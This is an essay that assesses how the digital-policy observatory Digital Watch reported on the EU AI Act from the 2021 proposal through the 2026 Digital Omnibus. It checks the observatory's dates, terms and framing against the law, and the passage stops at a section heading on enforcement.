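# How Digital Watch reported the EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to implementation

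## What Digital Watch is and what the AI Act does

Digital Watch is an online observatory of digital policy. Its team of about thirty specialists publishes news items, newsletters and reference pages on subjects from undersea cables to data protection. It has covered the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, since April 2021. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI and allows others only under strict conditions. It also places separate duties on companies that make large general models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The European Commission describes the Act on its *AI Act* page as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI.

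It matters who summarizes EU regulations and in what form, because few people outside Brussels read the original text. A diplomat at a small mission in Geneva, much like Digital Watch's intended reader, will probably learn about the Act from a summary.

### Who runs it, and for whom

Switzerland's Federal Department of Foreign Affairs and Federal Office of Communications set up the Geneva Internet Platform in 2014, according to the platform's *About GIP*. Both sit on its steering committee with the canton of Geneva. DiploFoundation (Diplo), which trains diplomats and has offices in Malta, Geneva, Belgrade and Washington, does the platform's daily work. Jovan Kurbalija heads both Diplo and the platform, so the two are not clearly separate in practice.

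The Geneva Internet Platform launched Digital Watch a year later, on 28 September 2015, with the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. In its press release, the Internet Society (2015) called it a tool for diplomats and other participants in internet policy, and said the site opened with 42 issues, 158 organisations, and 335 treaties and other policy instruments. The platform describes its target readers more narrowly, as practitioners and "especially diplomats working in the field, and communities from developing countries". Some of those countries have no permanent office in Geneva.

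The actual readership is much wider than that. Diplo's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) puts the site's active users at about 262,000 in 2022, 451,000 in 2023 and 798,000 in 2024. (Diplo gives the last rise as 57%, but its own figures work out at 77%. The 57% belongs to Diplo's other website.)

Digital Watch calls itself a "neutral one-stop shop". Its Swiss sponsorship partly supports its claim to neutrality on the AI Act, since Switzerland is not an EU member and had no vote on the law. But Diplo does receive some EU money. Since January 2024 it has coordinated the four-year, EU co-funded project Civil Society Alliances for Digital Empowerment (CADE). The project helps civil society groups take part in internet governance and has no stated link to Digital Watch's reporting on the Act. Diplo's published income statement shows €3.1 million for 2024 without a breakdown by funder, so the EU's share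 cannot be determined from it.

### Topics, actors and processes

The observatory's home page advertises "50+ issues, 500+ actors, 5+ processes". Issues are policy topics such as network security or the future of work. Actors are the governments, companies and organisations involved, and processes are negotiations that run over months or years, such as the UN talks on a cybercrime treaty.

The topics fall into seven "baskets": infrastructure, cybersecurity, human rights, legal, economic, development and sociocultural. Kurbalija drew up the first version of this scheme in 1997, and Digital Watch says a UN commission later used it to map international internet policy. AI has no basket of its own. The AI Act would fit at least three of them, because it is a product-safety law that also protects fundamental rights and shapes a market. Digital Watch acknowledges that many topics belong to more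 than one basket, and its home page now has a separate section for digital technologies alongside them.

### The update, the weekly and the monthly

Most of the observatory's reporting on the AI Act comes in three formats, which differ in length and in how much opinion they contain.

The shortest pieces are updates, which are news items about a single event. Diplo counted more than 3,000 of them in 2024, or about eight a day. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act officially comes into force* (2024) is typical. It summarises the staggered start dates, then explains in four paragraphs what the law is for, how it sorts AI systems and who will oversee it, with almost no commentary.

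DW Weekly is a digest that includes opinion. It opens with one longer "highlight", followed by a roundup of short items, and the 2023 issues close with a calendar for the week ahead and a reading list. Many items end with a line explaining why the news is relevant. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #111* (2023) covered the AI Act in its highlight, with a diagram of the legislative procedure and a guess at what governments would try to change. The tone is conversational and openly opinionated. A week earlier, the highlight in Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #110* (2023) was about whether new White House measures on AI would be enough, and its answer was "They're not". "Neutral" here seems to mean that the observatory belongs to no camp, though its writers do express their own judgements.

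The monthly newsletter has run since 2015, and in 2024 it appeared ten times, in English and French. It is the most carefully thought out of the three. The most important issue for the AI Act is number 59, Digital Watch's *In AI we trust?* (2021). This twelve-page issue lists the Commission's proposal first among the month's top trends, includes it in a survey of developments, and gives it a full-page legal analysis. The cover is dated 30 April 2021 and the imprint 5 May, so citations may use either date.

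That survey of developments is the "barometer". The editors grouped April's events under nine policy areas and labelled each one increasing, same or low relevance. The 2021 issue doesn't define the labels, but Digital Watch's *Internet Governance Barometer (April 2019)* (2019) does. There the barometer "indicates the presence of specific [internet governance] issues in the public policy debate" compared with the month before. By that definition, a label records whether people were talking about an area more than they had been. It doesn't measure how important the area is or how likely a proposal is to become law.

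In April 2021 six of the nine areas were rated "increasing". Infrastructure and global internet governance stayed the same, and sustainable development was "low", an odd label because it describes a level while the other two describe a change. Neither issue gives a counting method, so the ratings are probably best read as the editors' impression of the month. Each rating also applies to a whole area. The Commission's proposal appeared under "New technologies" with Brazil's new AI strategy, an American warning about discriminatory algorithms and British plans for the security of connected devices. The area's "increasing" rating covers all of these, not the AI Act alone.

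### Who writes it, and whether AI does

Both of the May 2023 issues of the weekly list Stephanie Borg Psaila, Diplo's director of digital policy, as author and Virginia Paque as editor. The monthly credits its contributors as a group. The imprint of issue 59 lists nine contributors, with Borg Psaila as editor, and the articles have no bylines.

Updates are harder to attribute. The text of the update on the AI Act's entry into force names no author. Diplo's annual report for 2024 lists an editor for Digital Watch, Andrijana Gavrilović, and five "Knowledge Fellows", two of whom it describes as content writers, but it does not specify who writes what.

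The same report discloses a fair amount about the use of AI in general. Kurbalija credits "enhanced AI-assisted curation" for part of the observatory's progress that year, and the list of Digital Watch's features for 2024 includes further integration of AI into "content production and delivery", such as AI-generated reporting and translation tools. Disclosure is complete for conference reports, which Diplo produces with its own system, DiploAI. Diplo (2025) says it piloted the system at a UN Security Council event in May 2023. A notice on Digital Watch's *UN Human Rights Council* page says the system generates such session reports automatically from the recording.

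News updates are a different product, and Diplo does not say in these documents that AI drafts them. "Curation" could mean finding, sorting or writing up stories. The disclosures show that AI has a part in how Digital Watch produces content in general, but not whether or how AI was used for any particular update on the AI Act.

### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The Commission presents this as a pyramid with four levels of risk, and Digital Watch has used the same four since its first newsletter on the proposal.

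- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses outright. Social scoring is one: rating people on their behaviour in a way that leads to unfair treatment. The Commission now counts nine prohibited practices, the ninth of which, covering "nudification" apps and AI-generated child abuse material, came in with a 2026 amendment.
- **High risk.** These systems are legal, but only if they meet strict requirements. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is an example.
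- **Limited risk.** Here the duty is to be open with people. A company that runs a chatbot has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** Everything else falls here, spam filters included, as the technology lawyers' site SCL explains in SCL's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024). The Act places no obligations on these systems, and most AI systems are of this kind.

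High-risk AI is lawful under conditions, but newcomers often confuse it with the prohibited level above it because "high-risk" sounds like something a regulator would forbid. The same technique can fall into either level depending on where it is used. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, so an employer may not use AI to read the emotions of staff. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally high-risk.

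The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system serves as a safety component in a product the EU already regulates, such as a surgical robot. The second is when it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, exam scoring or credit decisions. In both cases, the provider must put the system through an assessment before selling it. Providers who follow official European technical standards are presumed to comply, but standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that its author keeps up to date.

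### The separate rules for general-purpose models

Sorting by use works badly for large language models, because the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and its developer may not know which it will be used for. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made the gap hard to ignore. The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI models", though much of the 2023 debate, including Digital Watch's coverage, used "foundation models".

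The Act regulates general-purpose AI models according to their capability. All providers have some duties, and providers of the most capable models have more, because the law treats those models as carrying "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Parliament briefing lists OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples of general-purpose models.

The Act's rules for AI systems and its rules for models can both apply to one product. A model is the trained core, and a system is what a company builds around it for people to use. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model, the tool is subject to the duties for high-risk systems, and the company that made the model has separate duties for the model.

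### Who makes the law and who enforces it

Enforcement is divided the same way. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities in the member states enforce the rules for most AI systems, including the bans and the high-risk requirements. In the recruitment example, a complaint about the tool would normally go to a national authority, while the AI Office would handle a failing in the model. Digital Watch simplified this in its August 2024 update, which described the AI Office as overseeing enforcement of the whole Act and working with member states. That is passable as a summary, but a company using it to find its regulator could identify the wrong one.

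The Commission had also proposed the law, which no other body could do. The proposal then went to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit. Each writes its own amendments, and a proposal becomes law only when both accept the same wording. They usually reach agreement through trilogues, closed negotiations in which representatives of the Parliament and the Council bargain over the text with the Commission taking part. Outside reporters therefore depend on leaks, drafts and statements, which limits what any observatory can know during the talks.

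The AI Act took a little over three years to go through this process. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council settled its negotiating position in December 2022 and the Parliament approved its own in June 2023, which allowed the trilogues to begin. The two sides reached a political agreement in December 2023 and formally adopted the text in 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, *AI Act enters into force*, 2024). Its rules begin to apply in stages, the last of them in August 2028, after the 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties.

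## Reporting on the proposal and the negotiations, 2021 to 2023

Two newsletters, one from the start of the negotiations and one from near the end, best show how Digital Watch reported on the law while it was still changing. Issue 59 of the monthly newsletter appeared nine days after the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, and had to explain a long legal text to people who would probably never read it. By November 2023, when DW Weekly #138 appeared, the talks that negotiators hoped would be their last were nine days away, and the newsletter had to cover a dispute that was taking place in private.

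### The proposal on one page

Digital Watch (2021) published a one-page legal analysis in Issue 59, headed "The good, the bad, and the ugly". It went through the four risk levels in order and gave an example or two for most of them: some types of facial recognition and algorithms that manipulate people for banned uses, critical infrastructure and robot-assisted surgery for high risk, and chatbots for limited risk. It also explained that the proposal had criteria for adding other high-risk uses later, and it mentioned registration and penalties as well as the assessment before sale.

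Most of this matches the Commission's text, and it covers a lot for one page. The examples are weaker, because both high-risk ones concern physical danger. Neither shows the everyday uses in the proposal's annex, such as recruitment and credit decisions, which an ordinary person is most likely to meet. Digital Watch also left out social scoring by public authorities, one of only four kinds of practice the Commission wanted to ban. Registration applied only to the uses in the annex. The surgical robot came under the proposal through product-safety law, so its maker would not have had to register it.

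Digital Watch mentioned penalties but gave no amounts. The proposal set the highest fine at €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater.

### The gaps in the biometric ban

Digital Watch called the proposed rules "riddled with loopholes", and most of its examples concerned real-time biometric identification. Such systems typically compare the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of wanted persons. Critics complained that police could abuse the ban's exceptions for law enforcement, that the ban did not cover companies or other public bodies, and that it left out systems that work on images captured earlier.

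All three complaints were correct, but Digital Watch's wording made the first one confusing. It wrote that real-time systems "are generally banned", with some exceptions for law enforcement, which suggests that the ban applied to everyone and the police were partly exempt. In the Commission's text, the ban applied only to the police, because it covered only real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces "for the purpose of law enforcement". The second complaint, about companies, makes sense only if the ban was limited in this way. A careful reader could work this out from the page, but a hurried one would probably misunderstand whom the Commission meant to restrain.

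The exceptions also came with conditions that Digital Watch did not mention. Police could use the technology to look for victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. They needed permission from a judge or an independent authority, except in urgent cases, when they could ask afterwards. Knowing these conditions helps readers judge whether they are enough to prevent abuse. Companies also faced limits. Their systems would have counted as high-risk, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricted the use of biometric data.

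Digital Watch warned that companies could still use such systems on images captured earlier to identify people by race, gender or sexuality, although under heavy regulation. The gap was wider than it reported, because the proposal treated identifying individuals and sorting them into groups as separate activities. Identifying a person in a recording counted as high-risk, but sorting people by, for instance, ethnic origin or sexual orientation generally carried only a duty to inform those people.

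### Compliance costs and a forecast

Companies complained that the proposal contained too many obligations. Digital Watch countered with a quote from Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, who said Europe would get the full benefits of AI only "if we trust we can mitigate the associated risks". That is a reason to have rules, but it doesn't address the burden they would place on companies. Digital Watch seems to have noticed this, because it next wrote that big companies would find compliance difficult but possible, while start-ups might give up altogether.

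Nobody in this exchange estimated the cost of compliance, although the Commission had. Its explanatory memorandum put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Industry could dispute those estimates, but they would have given readers some idea of the scale. The proposal also included help for small firms, such as priority access to "sandboxes", where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. Issue 59 reported the worry about start-ups but left out both the estimates and the help for small firms.

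Digital Watch expected the law to take "years of readings, amendments, and lobbying". Elsewhere in the issue, it said politicians would have to decide which systems were too dangerous to allow, which to tolerate under regulation for the sake of innovation, and which to leave alone. That commentary does not mention large language models, which the Commission's proposal also left out.

### Parliament takes up foundation models

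The Council settled its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Digital Watch (2022) surveyed November's developments in its December newsletter, so the Council's decision fell just outside the period covered.

On 1 May 2023, DW Weekly #109 noted Parliament's political deal on the Act and promised coverage after the plenary vote. Ten days later, two committees voted on hundreds of amendments, and DW Weekly #111 made the Act its highlight before the plenary vote took place.

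The amendments created the category of foundation models. Digital Watch reported that providers of these models would have duties similar to those for high-risk systems, including safety checks and measures to reduce risk before release. They would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. To address the biometric gaps, Parliament's version banned real-time identification in public spaces by anyone, as well as the indiscriminate scraping of faces from social media and CCTV footage.

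Digital Watch then guessed which parts of the Act the trilogues might weaken. It expected little dispute over the duties for providers, because six months of ChatGPT had produced "a pretty clear understanding" of what such tools could do. It thought governments were more likely to protect their own freedom to use AI for public safety and national security. Its guess about providers was badly wrong, but its guess about governments was good, as the last hours of the talks would show.

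The signs were there within weeks. CADE's *Digital policy trends in June 2023* (2023) describes an open letter in which large European companies, Airbus and Siemens among them, warned that the Act could damage the EU's competitiveness. It also credits OpenAI with successful lobbying to keep its general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category. Microsoft and Google had argued along the same lines, that strict rules should apply to companies that put AI to high-risk uses and not to those that build general models. (Diplo coordinates CADE, and the text has the monthly's "top 3 trends" format, but it carries no Digital Watch credit and may not be the observatory's own.)

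Parliament approved its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the first trilogue began that evening, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe. Before the vote, Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #114* (2023) highlighted voluntary codes, including the AI Pact, which Commissioner Thierry Breton was promoting because legislation was taking so long. In July, Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #120* (2023) noted that civil rights groups were unhappy with the proposed Act. In Issue 84 of its monthly, for November 2023, Digital Watch (2023) mentioned the Act mainly to compare it with other governments' plans, such as President Biden's executive order on AI, and did not go into the negotiations.

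### The dispute in DW Weekly #138

The law had seemed close to completion until October, and Hogan Lovells' *Digital Transformation Notes* (2023) describes what followed as "twelfth hour discord". Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported that negotiators made progress at a trilogue on 24 October and set the next one for 6 December. Then three of the largest member states objected to the plan for foundation models.

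Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #138* (2023) put the dispute in its highlight, "EU warring on AI Act", and set it out in this order:

1. The negotiators had been working on a tiered approach to foundation models, with more regulation where the risk was greater.
2. France, Germany and Italy asked Spain, which held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member states, to retreat from it. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to draw up model cards, documents that describe a model's intended use, performance, limitations and possible biases. An EU body could help write the guidelines for these cards and oversee how developers applied them.
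3. Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting, to signal that a law without foundation models was politically unacceptable.
4. The Commission circulated a compromise. It brought back two tiers, but with weaker transparency duties, and added a non-binding code of conduct for models that posed a systemic risk.
5. Parliament refused this too. It would accept codes of practice only as a complement to transparency requirements for all foundation models.

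This is a clear account of talks that outsiders could follow only through leaks, and it is much more useful than a report that the negotiations had "stalled". But Digital Watch explained the tiered approach as "categorising AI into different risk bands", which sounds like the Act's four general levels of risk. The tiers in dispute applied only to foundation models, with basic duties for all of them and stricter ones for the most powerful. The account also gives no dates, so readers could not tell how quickly the positions had hardened.

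Digital Watch also didn't say why these three governments had objected. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29* mentions lobbying by AI startups against the regulation of foundation models, and France and Germany each had a startup building such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. That doesn't prove that the companies decided their governments' policy, but a diplomat trying to guess how much France or Germany would compromise would have wanted to know about them.

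A chart with the article compared five documents: the paper from the three governments, a compromise from the Spanish presidency, the adopted positions of Parliament and the Council, and the White House executive order. Digital Watch captioned it as a comparison of "key AI Act proposals", although the executive order was not a proposal for the Act. The chart omitted the Commission's compromise, which Digital Watch expected to be at the centre of further talks.

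The chart came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI and had campaigned for the Act to cover general-purpose models. Digital Watch credited the institute but did not tell readers about this campaigning. The chart may well be accurate in every cell, but the institute chose the rows. They included required safety obligations and the monitoring of computing power, and a proposal for self-regulation was bound to look weak on those measures. In May, Digital Watch had also adapted its diagram of the legislative process from the institute's AI Act website.

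Digital Watch ended the article by reporting that policymakers hoped to finish on 6 December, but that the chances of this were "currently looking slim". It added that a delay could make the EU miss its chance to set the "gold standard" for AI rules.

### What the negotiators agreed in December

The pessimism in DW Weekly #138 was reasonable when it was published on 27 November. That day, negotiators ended another technical meeting without any progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) reports that people had also been asking whether a deal was possible before the European elections of June 2024, let alone by the end of the year.

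The talks opened on Wednesday 6 December and ran for three days. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* reported that by Friday the negotiators had settled a number of points but still disagreed about prohibited practices, among other things. They reached agreement around midnight, so some accounts date the deal to 8 December and others to the 9th. DW Weekly #138 did not mention the disagreement over bans as an obstacle. DW Weekly #111 had come closer to anticipating it seven months earlier, when it expected governments to defend their own uses of AI.

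Digital Watch's "slim" was, like many others' forecasts, too gloomy about the chances of a political deal, which is probably what most readers in November wanted to know about. The meeting that opened on 6 December did produce a deal, but it was provisional. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* explains that the negotiators settled the last points as principles and left the drafting for later. The Council's press release, reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023), also uses the term "provisional agreement". Someone who took "finalise the act" to mean finishing the text would therefore have been right to doubt that it would happen.

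Wikborg Rein's *Update following the 9 December 2023 agreement on the AI Act* points out that the law still covered foundation models, despite objections from France, Germany and Italy. The tiers also stayed. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to prepare technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, according to Bird & Bird's *Political agreement on the AI Act*. Providers of the most powerful models, those with systemic risk, would also have to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

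Negotiators separated the tiers by the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ (10 septillion) operations in total, however long the training takes. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* mistakenly gives it as 10 septillion operations per second.

Codes of practice remained, but with a smaller role. They would spell out how providers of the most powerful models could meet their duties until official technical standards were ready, supplementing binding rules rather than replacing them. This was close to the position Digital Watch had attributed to Parliament in November. The three governments had wanted to rely mainly on codes. DW Weekly #138 had reported fears that the largest models would escape proper regulation, but the rules as written gave those models the most duties.

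Parliament got less of what it wanted on biometrics. Wikborg Rein reports that police could use remote identification for certain listed offences under judicial control, and that identification after the fact remained possible. Two of the gaps that Issue 59 described in 2021 therefore still existed in some form. The maximum fine had risen to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### Coverage after the deal

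It is unclear how Digital Watch first reported the agreement, because a search found neither DW Weekly #139 nor #140, and no monthly issue for December 2023. The observatory had followed the talks closely, so it probably covered the result. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #141* (2024), from 10 January, does not mention the deal, but it is mostly about the first days of the new year. Digital Watch (2024) included the Act among its highlights again in the weekly for 19–26 January.

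The last vote came in May 2024. In its summary of DW Weekly #161, Digital Watch (2024) reported that the "European Council" had given the Act final approval. The Council of the EU gave that approval. The European Council is a separate body, made up mainly of heads of state and government. German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* makes the same common mistake. Few people are likely to be misled by it, but readers of a diplomatic newsletter are among them. The approval came three years and one month after the Commission's proposal, so the forecast of "years" in Issue 59 was correct.

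## Reporting on entry into force, the code of practice and enforcement

After the Act became law, Digital Watch covered it mostly in updates of a few short paragraphs. These are easier to check than its 2023 newsletters because the Act's final text was public by then. Three updates each contain a wrong date: those on the Act's entry into force in August 2024, the final code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, and Meta's refusal to sign that code.

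An item that short has to leave out most conditions and exceptions. An omission is an error only if a reader who takes the sentence at face value would believe something false about the law.

### Start dates in the August 2024 update

Digital Watch wrote that the Act would apply in full 24 months after it entered into force, with four exceptions: six months for the bans, nine for codes of practice, 12 for the rules on general-purpose AI and governance, and 36 for high-risk obligations. The dates for the bans and the general-purpose AI rules were right. The codes had to be ready within nine months, and the general-purpose AI code was about two months late.

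The 36-month period was wrong for most high-risk systems. Article 113 of the original Act gave three years only to high-risk systems connected with products the EU already regulates, such as the surgical robot. Systems for the sensitive purposes in the annex, such as recruitment and credit decisions, had two years, like most of the Act. A company selling software that sorts CVs would have concluded from the update that it had until August 2027, a year longer than the law allowed. The update also contradicted itself. Further down, Digital Watch wrote that the whole Act would apply "in two years", with some provisions taking effect sooner, and did not mention any that would take effect later.

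The mistake probably did little harm, because the Digital Omnibus later moved the date for those systems to December 2027, a change nobody could have known about in 2024.

The table follows the timeline in the European Parliament briefing and gives the main dates as legislators first set them and as they now stand.

| Rules | Original date | After the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
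| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk systems for purposes listed in the annex | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
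| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" and AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

### What the code of practice does

The Act tells providers of general-purpose models what they have to do, but not in much detail how. The code of practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process open to companies, civil society and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. On its page about the code, European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it describes the result as a voluntary tool with three separately written chapters:

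- **Transparency.** This chapter contains a form on which a provider records the information about its model that the Act requires. It is for all providers of general-purpose models.
- **Copyright.** The Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and this chapter suggests practical ways to put one in place. It is also for all providers.
- **Safety and Security.** This chapter describes how to manage systemic risks. It concerns only the small number of companies whose models are advanced enough to carry the extra duties.

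A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. In July 2025, the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) added that the AI Office would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they kept to the code. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show by some other means that it meets them.

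The code also gives signatories less protection than an official technical standard would. According to the European Parliament briefing, only companies that follow harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models. The Commission points companies to the code instead.

### The update on the final code

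Digital Watch's *EU finalises AI code as 2025 compliance deadline approaches* is broadly accurate. It names the code's three subjects, reports that experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 participants, and gives August 2025 as the start of the duties for general-purpose models. It also reports that CCIA, a technology industry association, criticised the code as too heavy a burden on developers. Its statement that the Act was "approved in March 2024" is only partly right, because the Parliament voted for it then but the Council gave final approval in May.

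However, Digital Watch misdescribed the code, mostly by omitting the word "voluntary". It described the code's contents as rules "that developers must follow" and wrote that the code "mandates" documentation, lawful sourcing of content, risk management and a contact point for copyright complaints. This wording is partly justified, because the Act makes documentation and a copyright policy compulsory, and companies that sign the code commit themselves to its measures. But the code does not bind companies that haven't signed it. The risk management measures in its third chapter also apply only to models with systemic risk, so a small developer could have thought it had far more obligations than it did.

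Digital Watch also wrote that the Act "bans high-risk applications", such as emotion recognition at school or work, predictive policing and real-time biometric surveillance. All three are among the banned uses, although the bans on predictive policing and biometric surveillance are narrower than the sentence suggests. But "high-risk" is the wrong label, because high-risk systems are legal. The Commission's guidance, summarised in Reed Smith's *AI Act FAQs by EU Commission*, separates them from banned uses. The error matters most for readers who already know the term. A firm whose lawyers had told it that its recruitment tool was high-risk would have concluded from this update that the EU had banned the tool.

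The last problem is the timetable Digital Watch reported, in which enforcement would begin for existing models in August 2026, "while new ones will be subject to the rules a year earlier". The Commission's timetable starts enforcement in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones, as LexBlog reported at the time. Dipshan's *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act* gives the same 2027 deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

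The observatory had the order right, with new models first and existing ones a year later, but its date for existing models was a year too early. Whether its date for new models was right depends on what "subject to the rules" means. New models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not punish providers that didn't for the first year. The update seems to have merged this delay in enforcement with the further year the law gives older models. The mistake is understandable, but a provider relying on the update for a model already in use would have planned for the wrong year.

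### Meta's refusal, and who signed

The third update, *Meta pushes back on EU AI framework*, correctly called the code voluntary and said that it "encourages" good practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, had announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign. Kaplan called the code confusing and burdensome, objected to its requirements on reporting, risk assessment and data transparency, and argued that they could limit the open release of models. Meta also complained that the code went beyond the law.

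In an article about Meta, Digital Watch described the Act as "set to take effect from August 2025". By then it had been in force for nearly a year, and the first bans had applied since February. Only the duties for general-purpose models and some rules on governance and penalties were to start that August. The simplification is nearly harmless in this article, because Meta makes such models and August 2025 was the date that mattered to it. But it would mislead an employer who wanted to know whether emotion recognition at work was still allowed.

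The more serious weakness is that the observatory reported Meta's objections at length but did not explain the consequences for the company of refusing. A reader could easily think that Meta had opted out of the rules, when it had only turned down one way of showing that it followed them.

In the update, Digital Watch expected Microsoft to sign the code of practice, and it did. Digital Watch also suggested that Meta's refusal could encourage others to resist, but there is little evidence of that among the large American developers. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the French and German startups from the 2023 dispute, signed too. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta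 is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules depended on technical standards that did not exist. In May 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write them. According to the European Parliament briefing, the bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would postpone the high-risk rules and simplify others.

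*EU AI Act changes aim to ease high-risk compliance pressure* is Digital Watch's most accurate short item on the Act after it became law. It reported that the proposed changes would tie the high-risk deadlines to the availability of standards and guidance, drop the requirement that companies ensure AI literacy, and let the AI Office supervise some AI systems directly. It also noted that Parliament and the Council still had to agree, which left companies unsure what to prepare for.

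The legislators reached a provisional deal in early May 2026 that replaced the link to standards with fixed dates. Digital Watch's *Weekly #261 Pulling at the threads of AI governance* (2026) correctly reported these as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, a distinction the August 2024 update had missed. The weekly also reported that some relief for small firms would extend to slightly larger ones, and that both institutions still had to endorse the text.

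The editors then told compliance teams that "the transparency deadlines actually tightened", which is true only in comparison with the Commission's proposal. The original Act required providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content from August 2026. The Commission had suggested February 2027, and the legislators settled on 2 December 2026. Slaughter and May's *EU agree simplification of AI rules* points out that this still gave companies more time than the law then in force. The extra time was four months, for systems already on the market by 2 August. The editors may have had in mind teams that were counting on the Commission's date, which did lose two months.

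The weekly's account left out two other parts of the deal, both reported in Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* (2026). The legislators had excluded machinery from the Act, because other rules already covered it, and had agreed to ban AI that creates unauthorised sexually explicit images. Leaving a new ban out of even a short summary is hard to justify. This one was also topical, because in January the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X over manipulated sexual images linked to its Grok tool, though under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

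The legislators adopted the final text on 29 June 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), though the European Parliament briefing gives the date as 29 May. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply.

### Guidance for general-purpose models

By late April 2026, Digital Watch's front page featured a longer analysis of the rules for general-purpose models. Unlike the updates, Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* explains that models with systemic risk carry extra duties, and it contrasts the binding Act with non-binding work at the OECD and the UN.

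The Digital Watch article is wrong about enforcement. It says that the AI Office coordinates at EU level while "enforcement remains the responsibility of national authorities". That is fair for most AI systems, but the article is about general-purpose models, for which the AI Office has sole authority, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had explained in March. In August 2024, Digital Watch had oversimplified in the opposite direction by saying that the AI Office was in charge of enforcing the whole Act.

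The analysis also confuses models with systems. Its quoted definition of a general-purpose model, something that can "serve a variety of purposes", closely follows the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI *system*. The Act defines a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently, as STM's *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) model providers under the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out.

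Digital Watch gave no dates either. It said providers were preparing to meet "emerging obligations", although those obligations had already applied to new models for more than eight months. It also did not mention the code of practice, which by then was the Commission's recommended way of meeting them. A provider's compliance officer would have learned more from the two short updates of July 2025, despite their errors.

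Diplo's civil society project CADE covered the next round of guidance on its own site. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports a set of answers from the AI Office, which said that it had so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. It expected these to intensify after August 2026 and planned to use its formal powers where they were not enough. That is useful to know, because it suggests that a lack of fines in the first months would not mean a lack of supervision. (CADE also refers to the "future" code of practice, which the Commission had published the year before.)

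### What the Commission can enforce since August 2026

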